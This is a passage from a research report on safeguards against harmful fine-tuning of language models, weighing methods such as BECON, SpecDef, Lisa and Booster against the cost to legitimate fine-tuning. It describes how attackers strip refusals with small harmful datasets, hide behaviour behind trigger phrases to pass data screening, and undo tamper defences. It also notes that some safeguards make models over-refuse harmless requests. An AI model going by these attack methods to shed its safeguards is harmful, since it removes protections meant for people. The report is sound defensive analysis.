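Their explanation is that the condition number leaves out the slope. Each training step is the learning rate multiplied by the gradient, so a model on steep ground can still improve quickly even in a badly shaped valley. Their defence, BECON, therefore also tries to put the released model on a plateau, where the loss on harmful data is nearly flat. In simplified form, the objective is:

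$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1\big[L_{\text{H}}(\theta) - L_{\text{H}}(\theta - \rho\,\hat{g})\big] + \lambda_2 \min_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss from ordinary safety training on refusals, and $L_{\text{H}}$ is the error on harmful answers. The term in brackets is how much that error would fall after one small step of length $\rho$ in the attacker's direction, $\hat{g}$. Minimising it makes the error less sensitive to such a step.

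The last two terms deal with the condition number. The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute. BECON instead splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and calculates the gradient $g_k$ for each group. Training shrinks the smallest of these gradients and enlarges the largest, to spread the curvatures apart using little computation. This partly works against the flattening, but the flattening is weighted 50 times as heavily in the main experiments.

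Both parts seem to help. In the experiment with mathematics problems, spreading the curvatures alone reduced harmful answers from 24% to 20%, flattening alone reduced them to 10%, and the two together to 4%. *Antibody* (2026) describes another defence that starts by flattening the harmful loss, so that harmful examples produce negligible gradients when fine-tuning begins.

The BECON model is at a point where the loss on harmful data is flat but still high. The loss could also be flat if the model had already learned the harmful task, but it gave harmful answers to only 0.7% of test prompts before any attack.

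BECON's objective contains no harmless tasks at all, unlike the method of Zheng and colleagues. Nothing in it directly protects harmless learning, so its selectivity relies on harmless data having different gradients. The researchers tested this by comparing the BECON version of Llama-2-7B with a non-immunized model, as if both were open-weight releases:

| Test | Non-immunized (%) | BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|
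| **Before fine-tuning** | | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.66 | 45.14 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.94 | 42.54 |
| ARC (school science) | 76.30 | 71.74 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 58.96 | 55.26 |
| **After fine-tuning on the task** | | |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.90 | 93.50 |
| AG News (news topics) | 84.10 | 88.47 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.17 | 15.97 |

On these figures, BECON harmed the model's performance at release more than its ability to learn later. ARC and HellaSwag scores fell by about four points, while scores after fine-tuning rose on some tasks and fell on others. The fine-tuning results apparently come from single runs on tasks far from anything harmful, and the mathematics score shows a gain instead of a loss if plain safety training is the control.

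The harmless tests used settings at which the defence partly worked. After an attack with the same learning rate and number of passes, the BECON model gave harmful answers to about 26% of test prompts on average, compared with 55% for TAR in a single run. With longer attacks, harmful answers rose from 1% after 5 passes to 50% after 50, and higher learning rates had a similar effect. The researchers acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

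They also added the flattening and curvature terms to the unlearning method NPO on Zephyr-7B. With NPO alone, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 26% to 51% after three passes of relearning. With the extra terms, it stayed at about 26%. They trained the models only on forget-set text, so the results don't show whether the extra terms would also hinder training on harmless virology.

### SpecDef: steep for everyone

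*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati and colleagues, describes SpecDef, which makes the loss landscape extremely steep, whereas BECON flattens it. SpecDef does this by rewriting some of the model's weights without changing its answers.

For example, suppose a model's output is $a \times b \times x$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. Changing $b$ to 1,000 and $a$ to 0.001 leaves every output the same. But a small change to $a$ now moves the output 1,000 times as far as before, and the curvature in that direction is a million times greater. A learning rate that used to work now makes the model far overshoot its target. A rate low enough to be stable may be too low for the updates to have any practical effect.

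Raising a network's curvature through training is apparently much harder than raising it by rescaling. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes attempts to train a network to have higher curvature while keeping its outputs the same. The outputs drifted, and the curvature never reached the level that simple rescaling achieves.

SpecDef applies the rescaling to selected parts of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. This takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on four general benchmarks each changed by no more than a point, even when the multiplier was a billion.

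With a large enough multiplier, however, SpecDef made every fine-tuning run fail. Rosati and colleagues took a version of the model that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained it on WMDP questions. Without SpecDef, it scored above 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate they tried. With a multiplier of 10,000, its error on ordinary text doubled within 20 steps in every run. For training on harmful questions and answers, the multiplier had to be a million before every run failed this way. They count a ruined model as a successful defence because an attacker wants a model that works.

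SpecDef does not distinguish between an attacker and a hospital that wants a working model. Its definition covers training on any data, which the researchers list as a limitation. They report four kinds of attack on real models: relearning hazardous biology, answering harmful questions, generating nude images, and restoring an artist's style to an image generator. None of these attacks tests how well a protected model learns a harmless task.

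Two of their experiments come close, though. One trained an image generator to imitate Van Gogh, which is harmless in itself. Without protection, the generator recovered the style within 10 passes of LoRA training on 20 pictures, but with the strongest protection it produced only black images. An illustrator teaching the protected model a personal style would presumably get the same result. The other experiment trained very small networks to learn random numbers, which have no harmful content. These networks also needed more steps as the researchers increased the largest values in their weight matrices.

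SpecDef is therefore close to the extreme case that only the trainability condition rules out, a model that ordinary fine-tuning cannot improve.

### Selectivity or strength

Rosati and colleagues also looked for unusually large values in the weight matrices of models protected by earlier methods, including TAR and RepNoise, and found none. They suspect that these methods instead flatten the loss for particular data, which would help explain why a RepNoise model can still learn unrelated tasks.

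But the earlier methods were also easier to overcome. The researchers trained ten protected models on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. At the highest learning rate, each model took an average of between 20 and 126 steps to score above 60%, compared with 10 for an undefended Llama. The model with filtered pretraining data took the longest. Training on benchmark questions is an especially direct way to raise the score, so the models may not have regained broad expertise. Even so, none of the ten defences worked at every learning rate.

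The evidence so far suggests, but does not prove, a trade-off between selectivity and strength. Rosati and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by raising curvature only in the directions that harmful data use, and cite Zheng and colleagues as a starting point. The two-feature example suggests that this would be hardest for related subjects such as virology and immunology, which probably share many of those directions.

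*Gradient Immunity* (2026) instead uses the null space, the directions in which a change has no effect. It reports that in six combinations of model and dataset, the protected models could still separate safe inputs from harmful ones during continued training on harmless data. This is evidence that harmless training need not destroy a safeguard or make a model reject everything, but it does not establish how much the models learned from the harmless data.

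### Who bears the cost?

Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable attacker can restore fast training after a defence like SpecDef, using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model. They conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot guarantee security and mainly deters attackers with little skill or money.

A well-funded group that wants to misuse the model can hire an expert and pay for the extra computing that the defence requires, but a hospital with one engineer probably can't. In that case, the defence would stop the hospital and only delay the group. It would still stop an amateur attacker, at least until someone published an unprotected copy.

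Rosati and colleagues see more promise in preventing accidents, such as a company accidentally removing its model's refusals while training it on harmless data. This is a real problem, but SpecDef prevents it only by stopping the company from training the model at all. Only companies that fine-tune face this risk, so a defence would have to be selective to help them.

The burden on other people is smaller. Applying BECON to Llama-2-7B took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as TAR or RepNoise, but the developer has to do this only once. Applying SpecDef to every layer can roughly double the size of a model, so everyone who runs it would need more memory. Protecting only a few layers avoids most of this increase.

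Developers could at least estimate before release how much a defence would slow fine-tuning in particular fields. For a defence based on curvature, they could measure the condition number on samples of immunology, economics and legal text, with and without the defence. A large rise for immunology alone would suggest that the defence affects users whose work is close to the harmful domain. A rise for all three would suggest that it affects training in general, as SpecDef does. A high condition number does not prove that training is slow, so developers would then need to test this by fine-tuning the model on the fields that looked worst.

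## What do safeguards cost the customers of hosted fine-tuning services?

In published tests, the safeguards in hosted fine-tuning usually lower a model's score on the customer's task by a few points or less. Rejected jobs and lost access may hurt customers more. Providers sometimes reject harmless jobs, and OpenAI and Microsoft don't say how often. OpenAI is also closing its service, though the reason it gave customers was not safety.

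A provider that runs the training can inspect the customer's data, control the training and test the result before anyone uses it. It therefore doesn't need a defence like SpecDef, which makes a model hard for everyone to train.

### Why providers intervene

Some customers may upload harmful data on purpose, and this kind of attack is cheap. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of training on OpenAI's service compromised a GPT model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that honest customers can weaken a model's refusals too.

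Newer models also answer more harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on each of three harmless tasks. The original model answered 1.5% of harmful requests. This rose to 7.6% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, 18.5% after writing database queries, and 30.9% after summarising conversations. They also used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 to write database queries, and its rate rose from 0 to 12.4%. OpenAI let them use the finished model, so it presumably passed the company's safety tests.

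In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,350 harmless passages from books. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then averaged 0.35 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. TamperBench reports worst cases, so an ordinary customer would probably see a smaller effect.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) partly explains why fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Refusals depend on a few directions in a model's internal activity, and training on a new task can push the activity along those directions. Asif and Amiri demonstrated this with ten harmful examples, so it is less certain that harmless data weaken refusals in the same way.

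### Where a provider can step in

A provider can screen the data before training. One method, SEAL, learns to rank a customer's examples by safety and gives the risky ones less weight. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that this does not reduce task quality. But Hossain and colleagues point out that attackers can write data that pass screening, for example by hiding the harmful behaviour behind a trigger phrase. Screening is therefore likely to catch careless customers more reliably than skilled attackers.

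During training, the provider can mix in safety examples of its own. Lisa alternates between phases of safety training and phases of training on the customer's data. In each phase it minimises:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{last}} \rVert^2$$

$L$ is the error on that phase's data, $\theta_{\text{last}}$ is the set of weights at the end of the previous phase, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from those weights. The penalty stops each phase from undoing the other, but it also limits how far the customer's data can change the model.

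Other methods steer the changes that fine-tuning makes. RefusalGuard freezes the model and trains small edits to its internal activity, penalizing any part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions. Asif and Amiri report that this keeps refusals close to their original level while task performance remains competitive.

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects the LoRA update after training. It treats the difference in weights between the safety-trained model and a version without safety training as the directions that matter for safety. In layers where the customer's update departs too far from those directions, Safe LoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. A strict setting could therefore discard some of what the customer taught the model. The two comparisons below do not include Safe LoRA, so they don't measure this loss.

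The provider applies Booster while training the model to refuse harmful requests, before any customer fine-tunes it. Booster reduces how much a single step of harmful training would help an attacker. BECON's flattening term has the same purpose.

### Lisa and Booster in a simulated service

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compared several of these methods in a simulated hosted service. The researchers prepared Llama-2-7B in different ways, then fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 1,000 examples, which were either all GSM8K mathematics problems or 80% mathematics and 20% harmful material. The figures are averages of three runs.

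| Safeguard | Accuracy, clean data (%) | Harmful answers, clean data (%) | Accuracy, 20% harmful data (%) | Harmful answers, 20% harmful data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 12.23 | 2.05 | 10.90 | 23.94 |
| Vaccine | 12.27 | 1.29 | 11.77 | 23.60 |
| Lisa | 9.97 | 0.95 | 9.23 | 5.86 |
| Booster | 16.53 | 1.38 | 16.43 | 9.06 |
| BECON | 15.97 | 1.86 | 15.43 | 3.72 |

Lisa prevented about three quarters of the harmful answers when the data included harmful examples. It was a poor trade for an honest customer, because the model gave few harmful answers anyway when the data was clean. Lisa removed about half of those and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

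That is almost a fifth of the model's accuracy, but the fraction is large mainly because Llama-2-7B is so bad at mathematics. With 20% harmful data, Lisa lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 1.8 points from 56.7 and Qwen2-7B's by 0.8 points from 64.7. On the two easier tasks, film reviews and news topics, it lowered each of the three models' accuracy by less than one point.

Booster was better for the customer but protected less well as the share of harmful data grew. With 25% harmful data, the model trained with Booster gave harmful answers to 13.5% of test prompts, compared with 8.2% for Lisa and 7.1% for BECON. TamperBench found that Booster fails against full-strength attacks, but this matters less in a hosted service, where the provider can limit the training. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster's settings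 lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

### Why would a defence raise accuracy?

Booster and BECON score about four points higher than plain safety training on clean data, although neither defence teaches the model any mathematics. The most likely reason is that plain safety training lowers accuracy, and Booster and BECON lower it less. The paper's non-immunized model scored 18.17%, higher than the model with either defence.

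The defences might also help by stopping harmful examples from interfering with the mathematics. This can explain only a small part of the difference, because Booster already led by 4.3 points with clean data, and adding harmful examples widened its lead only to 5.5.

The researchers also tested BECON's two parts separately, with 20% harmful data. Each part alone raised accuracy by about 4 points, and both together by 4.5. If the parts helped in different ways, one would expect the combined gain to be larger. Perhaps any additional training goal keeps the model from fitting its refusal examples too closely, but the researchers did not test this.

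Booster also beat plain safety training at mathematics on the stronger models, by 2.2 points on Gemma-2-9B and 4.0 on Qwen2-7B, so the result isn't limited to a model with very low scores. On film reviews and news topics, the differences were small and neither method was consistently better. The evidence suggests that these defences interfere less with learning school mathematics than plain safety training does, but it doesn't show that they help customers in general.

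### A task with more to learn

Zhang and colleagues provide a better test of what customers lose, because the task was almost new to the model and they report the model's score before training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data to write database queries. The task score, out of 100, measures how closely the wording of the model's queries matches that of the correct ones.

| Method | Harmful requests answered (%) | Task score | Retained gain |
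|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 14.9 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 99.4 | 100% |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 94.3 | 94% |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9 | 91.5 | 91% |
| Antidote | 10.8 | 92.5 | 92% |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3 | 98.5 | 99% |
| Repair with one example | 0.0 | 99.4 | 100% |

BackdoorAlign adds safety examples that begin with a secret phrase, Antidote removes weights that seem harmful once training is over, and ConstrainedSFT limits changes to the first few words of an answer. Even when a safeguard retains more than 90% of the gain from fine-tuning, the loss may matter, because a database query with one wrong word may not run. With Lisa, the gap to a perfect score was almost ten times as large as with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference that a programmer would probably notice.

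Lisa also gave much less protection here than in the mathematics experiment. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes experiments in which Lisa greatly reduced harmfulness and preserved accuracy, even when safety examples were used in only a tenth of the training steps. Both less favourable results come from researchers promoting rival methods, who may not have found Lisa's best settings.

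Repairing the model after fine-tuning looks like the best option. Zhang and colleagues trained the finished model for ten passes on a single example, in which it refuses to explain how to bypass security checks. This took about a minute. On three newer models and three harmless tasks, the repair lowered task scores by at most 0.3 points. It worked less well on Mistral 7B, which still answered 16 to 19% of harmful requests, below its original 23.6%.

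The repair might be less suitable for a security firm, because a model trained to refuse a security question might also start refusing legitimate security questions. Tests of database queries and general knowledge would not reveal this.

### Current rules at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI still lets its remaining customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions on examples of correct answers. Its guide also describes training on images, on pairs of better and worse answers, and, for reasoning models, on scores from a grader.

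After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, illicit acts, propaganda and sensitive data. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. The customer can then add training data to correct the problem.

Some of these categories could affect legitimate specialists. The violence category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", as many emergency medical records and criminal judgments do. It lists no exception for medicine or law, although the sexual content category has one for education and wellness.

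Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older guide that covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes checks before and after training. A job fails if the data contain too much violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. Microsoft then simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks it if it produces too much harmful content. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. They don't pay for rejected jobs.

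A customer's model could fail the safety test after training even if the data is harmless, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Providers could avoid some of these failures by restoring each model's refusals before testing it, instead of leaving the customer to work out what went wrong.

### Wrongly rejected jobs

Neither guide gives the thresholds or the rate at which the checks reject harmless jobs. No provider appears to publish error rates, so the main public evidence is customer complaints.

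The clearest case is in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses, and the model failed the safety tests. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, settings and random seed, and it failed too. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

Other complaints are harder to judge. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 mini after accepting it for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in the file, even at a very strict setting. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a similar mismatch on Microsoft's service, which rejected the data for violence. But the public tool may not check for everything the providers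 prohibit, and outsiders can't inspect the data.

In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several customers lost fine-tuning jobs because the safety test failed to run. At least one had data unrelated to the categories in the error message.

None of these complaints clearly comes from medicine, security, law or content moderation, where one would expect the most mistakes. This is only weak evidence that mistakes are rare in those fields, because customers with confidential data may be reluctant to discuss them on a public forum.

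Even a low error rate could mean that most rejected jobs are harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 jobs are malicious, and that the checks block 9 of those 10 but also block 1% of the harmless ones. About 100 harmless jobs would then be rejected, making up more than 90% of all rejected jobs. An honest customer would have a 1% chance of rejection on average, but the risk could be much higher for a hospital or a moderation team.

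Providers could have people review a sample of rejected jobs, then publish rejection rates by field. Outsiders could also submit harmless datasets on toxicology, malware, criminal law and abusive language. If a provider accepted 100 out of 100 such datasets in one field, its true rejection rate for similar data would probably be below 3%.

### The withdrawal of OpenAI's service

OpenAI's customers will lose more from the end of the service than from any of these safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The deadline for all new training jobs is January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with all the models that customers fine-tuned from them, so someone who trains GPT-4.1 just before the deadline will be able to use the result for little more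 than a week.

The email Sawers quotes attributes the decision to better models and cheaper prompting, not to misuse. The database experiment fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5 before fine-tuning and 100 afterwards, so fine-tuning could add little, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 14.9. But the experiment used a standard public task, and on C3 AI's private programming system, commercial models did much worse without fine-tuning.

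Other large providers have not followed OpenAI. In February 2026, a Microsoft blog post announced that existing customers could continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026). In April, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of the reasoning model o4-mini available from more than 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026). As of May, according to Sawers, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. An OpenAI customer who still needs a specialised model can move to one of these services or to an open-weight model, but will have to repeat the training and testing.

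## Do safeguards hinder models that are updated repeatedly?

Over three to five successive updates, the better safeguards have only slightly reduced a language model's ability to learn new tasks. But a hospital that updates its model every month for five years will make sixty updates, and few experiments have tested that many. Long sequences are a particular concern because some safeguards add a restriction with each update and never remove the old ones.

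### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Doctors adopt new drugs and legislatures change tax law, so a specialised model needs further training from time to time. In continual learning, a model trains on a series of tasks, or on data from successive periods, and should learn the new material without forgetting the old.

Repeatedly updating a model can fail in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from earlier ones. In loss of plasticity, the model gets worse at learning new tasks, even if it remembers the earlier ones well. Freezing the weights would prevent all forgetting, but it would also stop the model from learning anything new.

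Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did no better than a linear network, a much simpler kind of model. A penalty on large weights, similar to weight decay, kept a network learning well for at least 5,000 tasks. Continually resetting a few little-used units to random values worked even better.

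Language models seem to lose plasticity slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its error fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the effect was small and began later in larger models. They fitted a formula to these results and used it to estimate that the slowdown would begin at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This is a long extrapolation, but it agrees with what Springer and colleagues found when they varied the length of pretraining.

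Fine-tuning uses far less text. Three passes through 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 15 million tokens, so it would take more than 300 such updates to use as much text as a single language task in that experiment. Ordinary loss of plasticity is therefore unlikely to stop a hospital's model from learning, unless pretraining has already made the model less plastic. If the model does stop learning, safeguards that restrict each update are a more plausible cause.

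### The cost of protecting a direction

To preserve a safeguard, a developer can stop training from changing the weights in directions that matter for it. (A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights.) If $v$ is a protected direction of length 1 and $g$ is the step that training would otherwise take, projection removes the part of the step that lies along $v$:

$$g' = g - (g \cdot v)\,v$$

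Suppose a model has only two weights, the protected direction is $(1, 0)$, and the most useful step has length 10.

| Angle between the step and the protected direction | Step before | Step after | Length that survives | Improvement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (perpendicular) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 100% | 100% |
| 45° | (7.1, 7.1) | (0, 7.1) | 71% | 50% |
| 0° (parallel) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% |

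At 45 degrees, the surviving step is shorter and no longer points in the most useful direction, so a small step brings only half the improvement. More steps might make up for this if the model can reach a good solution without moving along $v$, but in the parallel case the model can't move at all.

A method called A-GEM restricts the user's training less. It compares the user's step with the step that would most improve safety, and projects the user's step only if the two conflict. It would not change a step that happened to help safety.

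Protecting even a few directions in a model's weights can reduce what it gains from fine-tuning. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) protected about eight directions in each set of LoRA weights. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, strict projection lowered the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. The model had started at 38.2, so its retained gain was 82%. The sets they examined most closely had 131,072 weights each, so a random step would have lost almost nothing. Useful steps evidently overlap with the protected directions far more than chance would predict.

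Guo and colleagues recovered most of this loss by relaxing the projection in layers that mattered less for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that the directions important for safety cannot be cleanly separated from the others. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead restricts the developer's safety training, removing from each safety update the part that lies along directions important for general ability. Users who later fine-tune the model can still change any direction.

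### Safety after one task

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety training as a model's first task and a customer's fine-tuning as its second. They then tried several standard methods for preventing forgetting on Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Harmful requests answered after mathematics (%) | Mathematics score (%) | Harmful requests answered after coding (%) | Coding score (%) |
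|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER replays stored safety examples and keeps the model's outputs on them close to the original ones. EWC, which penalises changes to weights that seem important for safety, cut the model's coding score by more than half, while A-GEM and DER caused only small losses. Their losses of two or three points in mathematics could be due to chance, since the test had only 500 questions.

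### Safety after several tasks

Guo and colleagues measured safety as they fine-tuned a model on five fields in turn. Their safety score combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, with a maximum of 100. Interleaving means mixing 10% safety data into each field's training set.

| Safety score | At release | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
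|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Interleaving | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor combines the relaxed projection with a penalty for changing the model's answers to safety examples, and gives the model extra safety training if its refusals weaken too much. After training on three fields, its average task score was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA, so it kept 95% of LoRA's gain. After five fields, it scored slightly higher than LoRA, 58.9 to 57.8. The paper repeats one task score for the first three stages, so it doesn't show how learning changed between them. An average over several fields also mixes how well the model learned the latest field with how much it retained from earlier ones.

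The safety score does not count refusals of harmless requests, which are a serious drawback of some methods. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models to write code, summarise German text and answer science questions, in all six possible orders. The last column shows the result of mixing 500 stored safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples while keeping the model's outputs on the safety examples close to its original outputs.

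| Harmful requests answered, average of six orders (%) | At release | After one task | After two | After three | After three, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 | 1.1 |

The order of updates mattered a great deal. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% after sequences that ended with them. A provider that tests each kind of update separately could miss this.

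Replay barely affected learning. Mistral's coding score rose from 9.8 at release to 53.6 with replay and 54.1 without. But with replay, Mistral refused 61.5% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 13.0% at release. Matching the original outputs without training on the stored refusals avoided most of this increase, but in the three orders tested, Mistral still answered 46.7% of harmful requests, close to its original rate.

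### Anti-tamper methods over a sequence

Guo and colleagues also tested an anti-tamper method, Vaccine, by applying it once and then fine-tuning the model on harmless data from medicine, law and code in turn. The final safety score was 58.9, better than the 43.6 for ordinary LoRA but far below SafeAnchor's 85.2. The average task score was 58.6, a retained gain of 83%. Vaccine therefore reduced learning about as much as strict projection did, but protected the model much less.

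The SafeAnchor paper did not test RepNoise or TAR on its sequence of updates, and it mentions combining SafeAnchor with TAR only as future work. The original experiments with TAR, RepNoise, SEAM and CTRAP measured learning on each harmless task separately, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would learn in its tenth update.

Defences that make a model collapse under harmful training could be especially risky for models that are updated many times. If each harmless update had a 2% chance of resembling an attack closely enough to trigger a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse over sixty updates would be about 70%.

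### Repeated unlearning

Developers may also have to remove knowledge repeatedly, as people ask them to delete personal data or new hazards are discovered. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that each removal starts from a model that earlier removals have degraded. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that a series of removals damages the model more than the same removals do separately, even when the model forgets roughly as much.

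Estimates of how much repeated unlearning damages a model vary widely. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, each request often reduces a model's usefulness by much more than 3%. Even if each request removed only 3% of the remaining usefulness, a model would keep only about 54% after 20 requests. But in *FIT to Forget* (2026), Xu, Du and colleagues put Llama-3-8B through 300 requests, and some methods did far less damage than that. Their method, FIT, skips redundant material, chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request, and changes only a quarter of the layers.

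| After 300 requests | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Similarity to the reference on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, never trained on the deleted text | 66.0 | 58.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 0.09 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 0.71 |

The last column shows performance on text that the model was supposed to keep but that resembles the deleted text in kind. With NPO, the model lost only about eight points on general knowledge but nearly all of its performance on this similar text. As with RMU and virology, a general benchmark would miss most of the harm.

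Projection can reduce the damage from repeated unlearning, but it hinders later updates. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops each new unlearning request from changing how the model responds to text it has already forgotten. On a 1-billion-parameter model, five rounds of gradient ascent lowered a general usefulness score from 0.599 to 0.159 without projection, and to 0.461 with it.

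However, the protected directions only accumulate. Each request can add up to 256 per layer, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could run out of free directions after eight requests. Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that no update following the rule could then change that layer. They tested only five requests. Discarding the less important directions makes the protected sets grow more slowly but weakens the protection. A user could ignore the rule and fine-tune the layer, but this might bring back the deleted material.

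None of these scores measures how well a model learns new tasks after repeated unlearning. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their models after unlearning, but to test whether the deleted content would return. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* lists how to alternate unlearning with ongoing learning as an unanswered question.

### From five updates to sixty

Short experiments could easily miss a gradual loss of fine-tunability. Some of the networks that Dohare and colleagues trained got better at learning before they got worse, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues warn that even eight tasks may be too few to reveal the decline. SafeAnchor's safety score fell by about two points per update. At that rate, the score would be about 72 after ten updates, but five updates are too few to establish a trend.

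SafeAnchor has also avoided accumulating protected directions so far. After each update, it merges the old and new ones and drops the weakest, which kept the number at about eight per set of weights through three updates. Over dozens of updates, it might drop some that still matter for safety.

A better experiment would adapt the Vietnamese test. Researchers would update a safeguarded model and an untreated control dozens of times with the same harmless data. Every few updates, they would fine-tune a copy of each on a task outside the sequence, then discard the copies. If the retained gain fell from 95% after the first update to 70% after the fortieth, that would show that the safeguard was gradually making the model harder to fine-tune. The outside tasks should again include some close to the restricted subject.

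Users who keep their old data can avoid much of the problem by starting each update from the released model and training it on all the data collected so far, so that erosion and restrictions don't build up. With sixty equal monthly batches, this takes about 30 times as much total training as updating the latest version each month, which may still be practical for small LoRA runs. A hospital that has to delete old patient records would find this harder because it would lose that training data.

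## How should developers weigh fine-tunability against misuse when they release a model?

Before releasing their open-weight models, OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked whether malicious fine-tuning would make the new model more dangerous than the open models people could already download. Both concluded that it would add little danger and released the weights. This test is sensible for a model that trails its rivals but less helpful for one that would lead them, because the developer may have to choose between adding a safeguard that hinders some users and keeping the weights private.

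### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model itself. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and largely preserved its general ability. Then they trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

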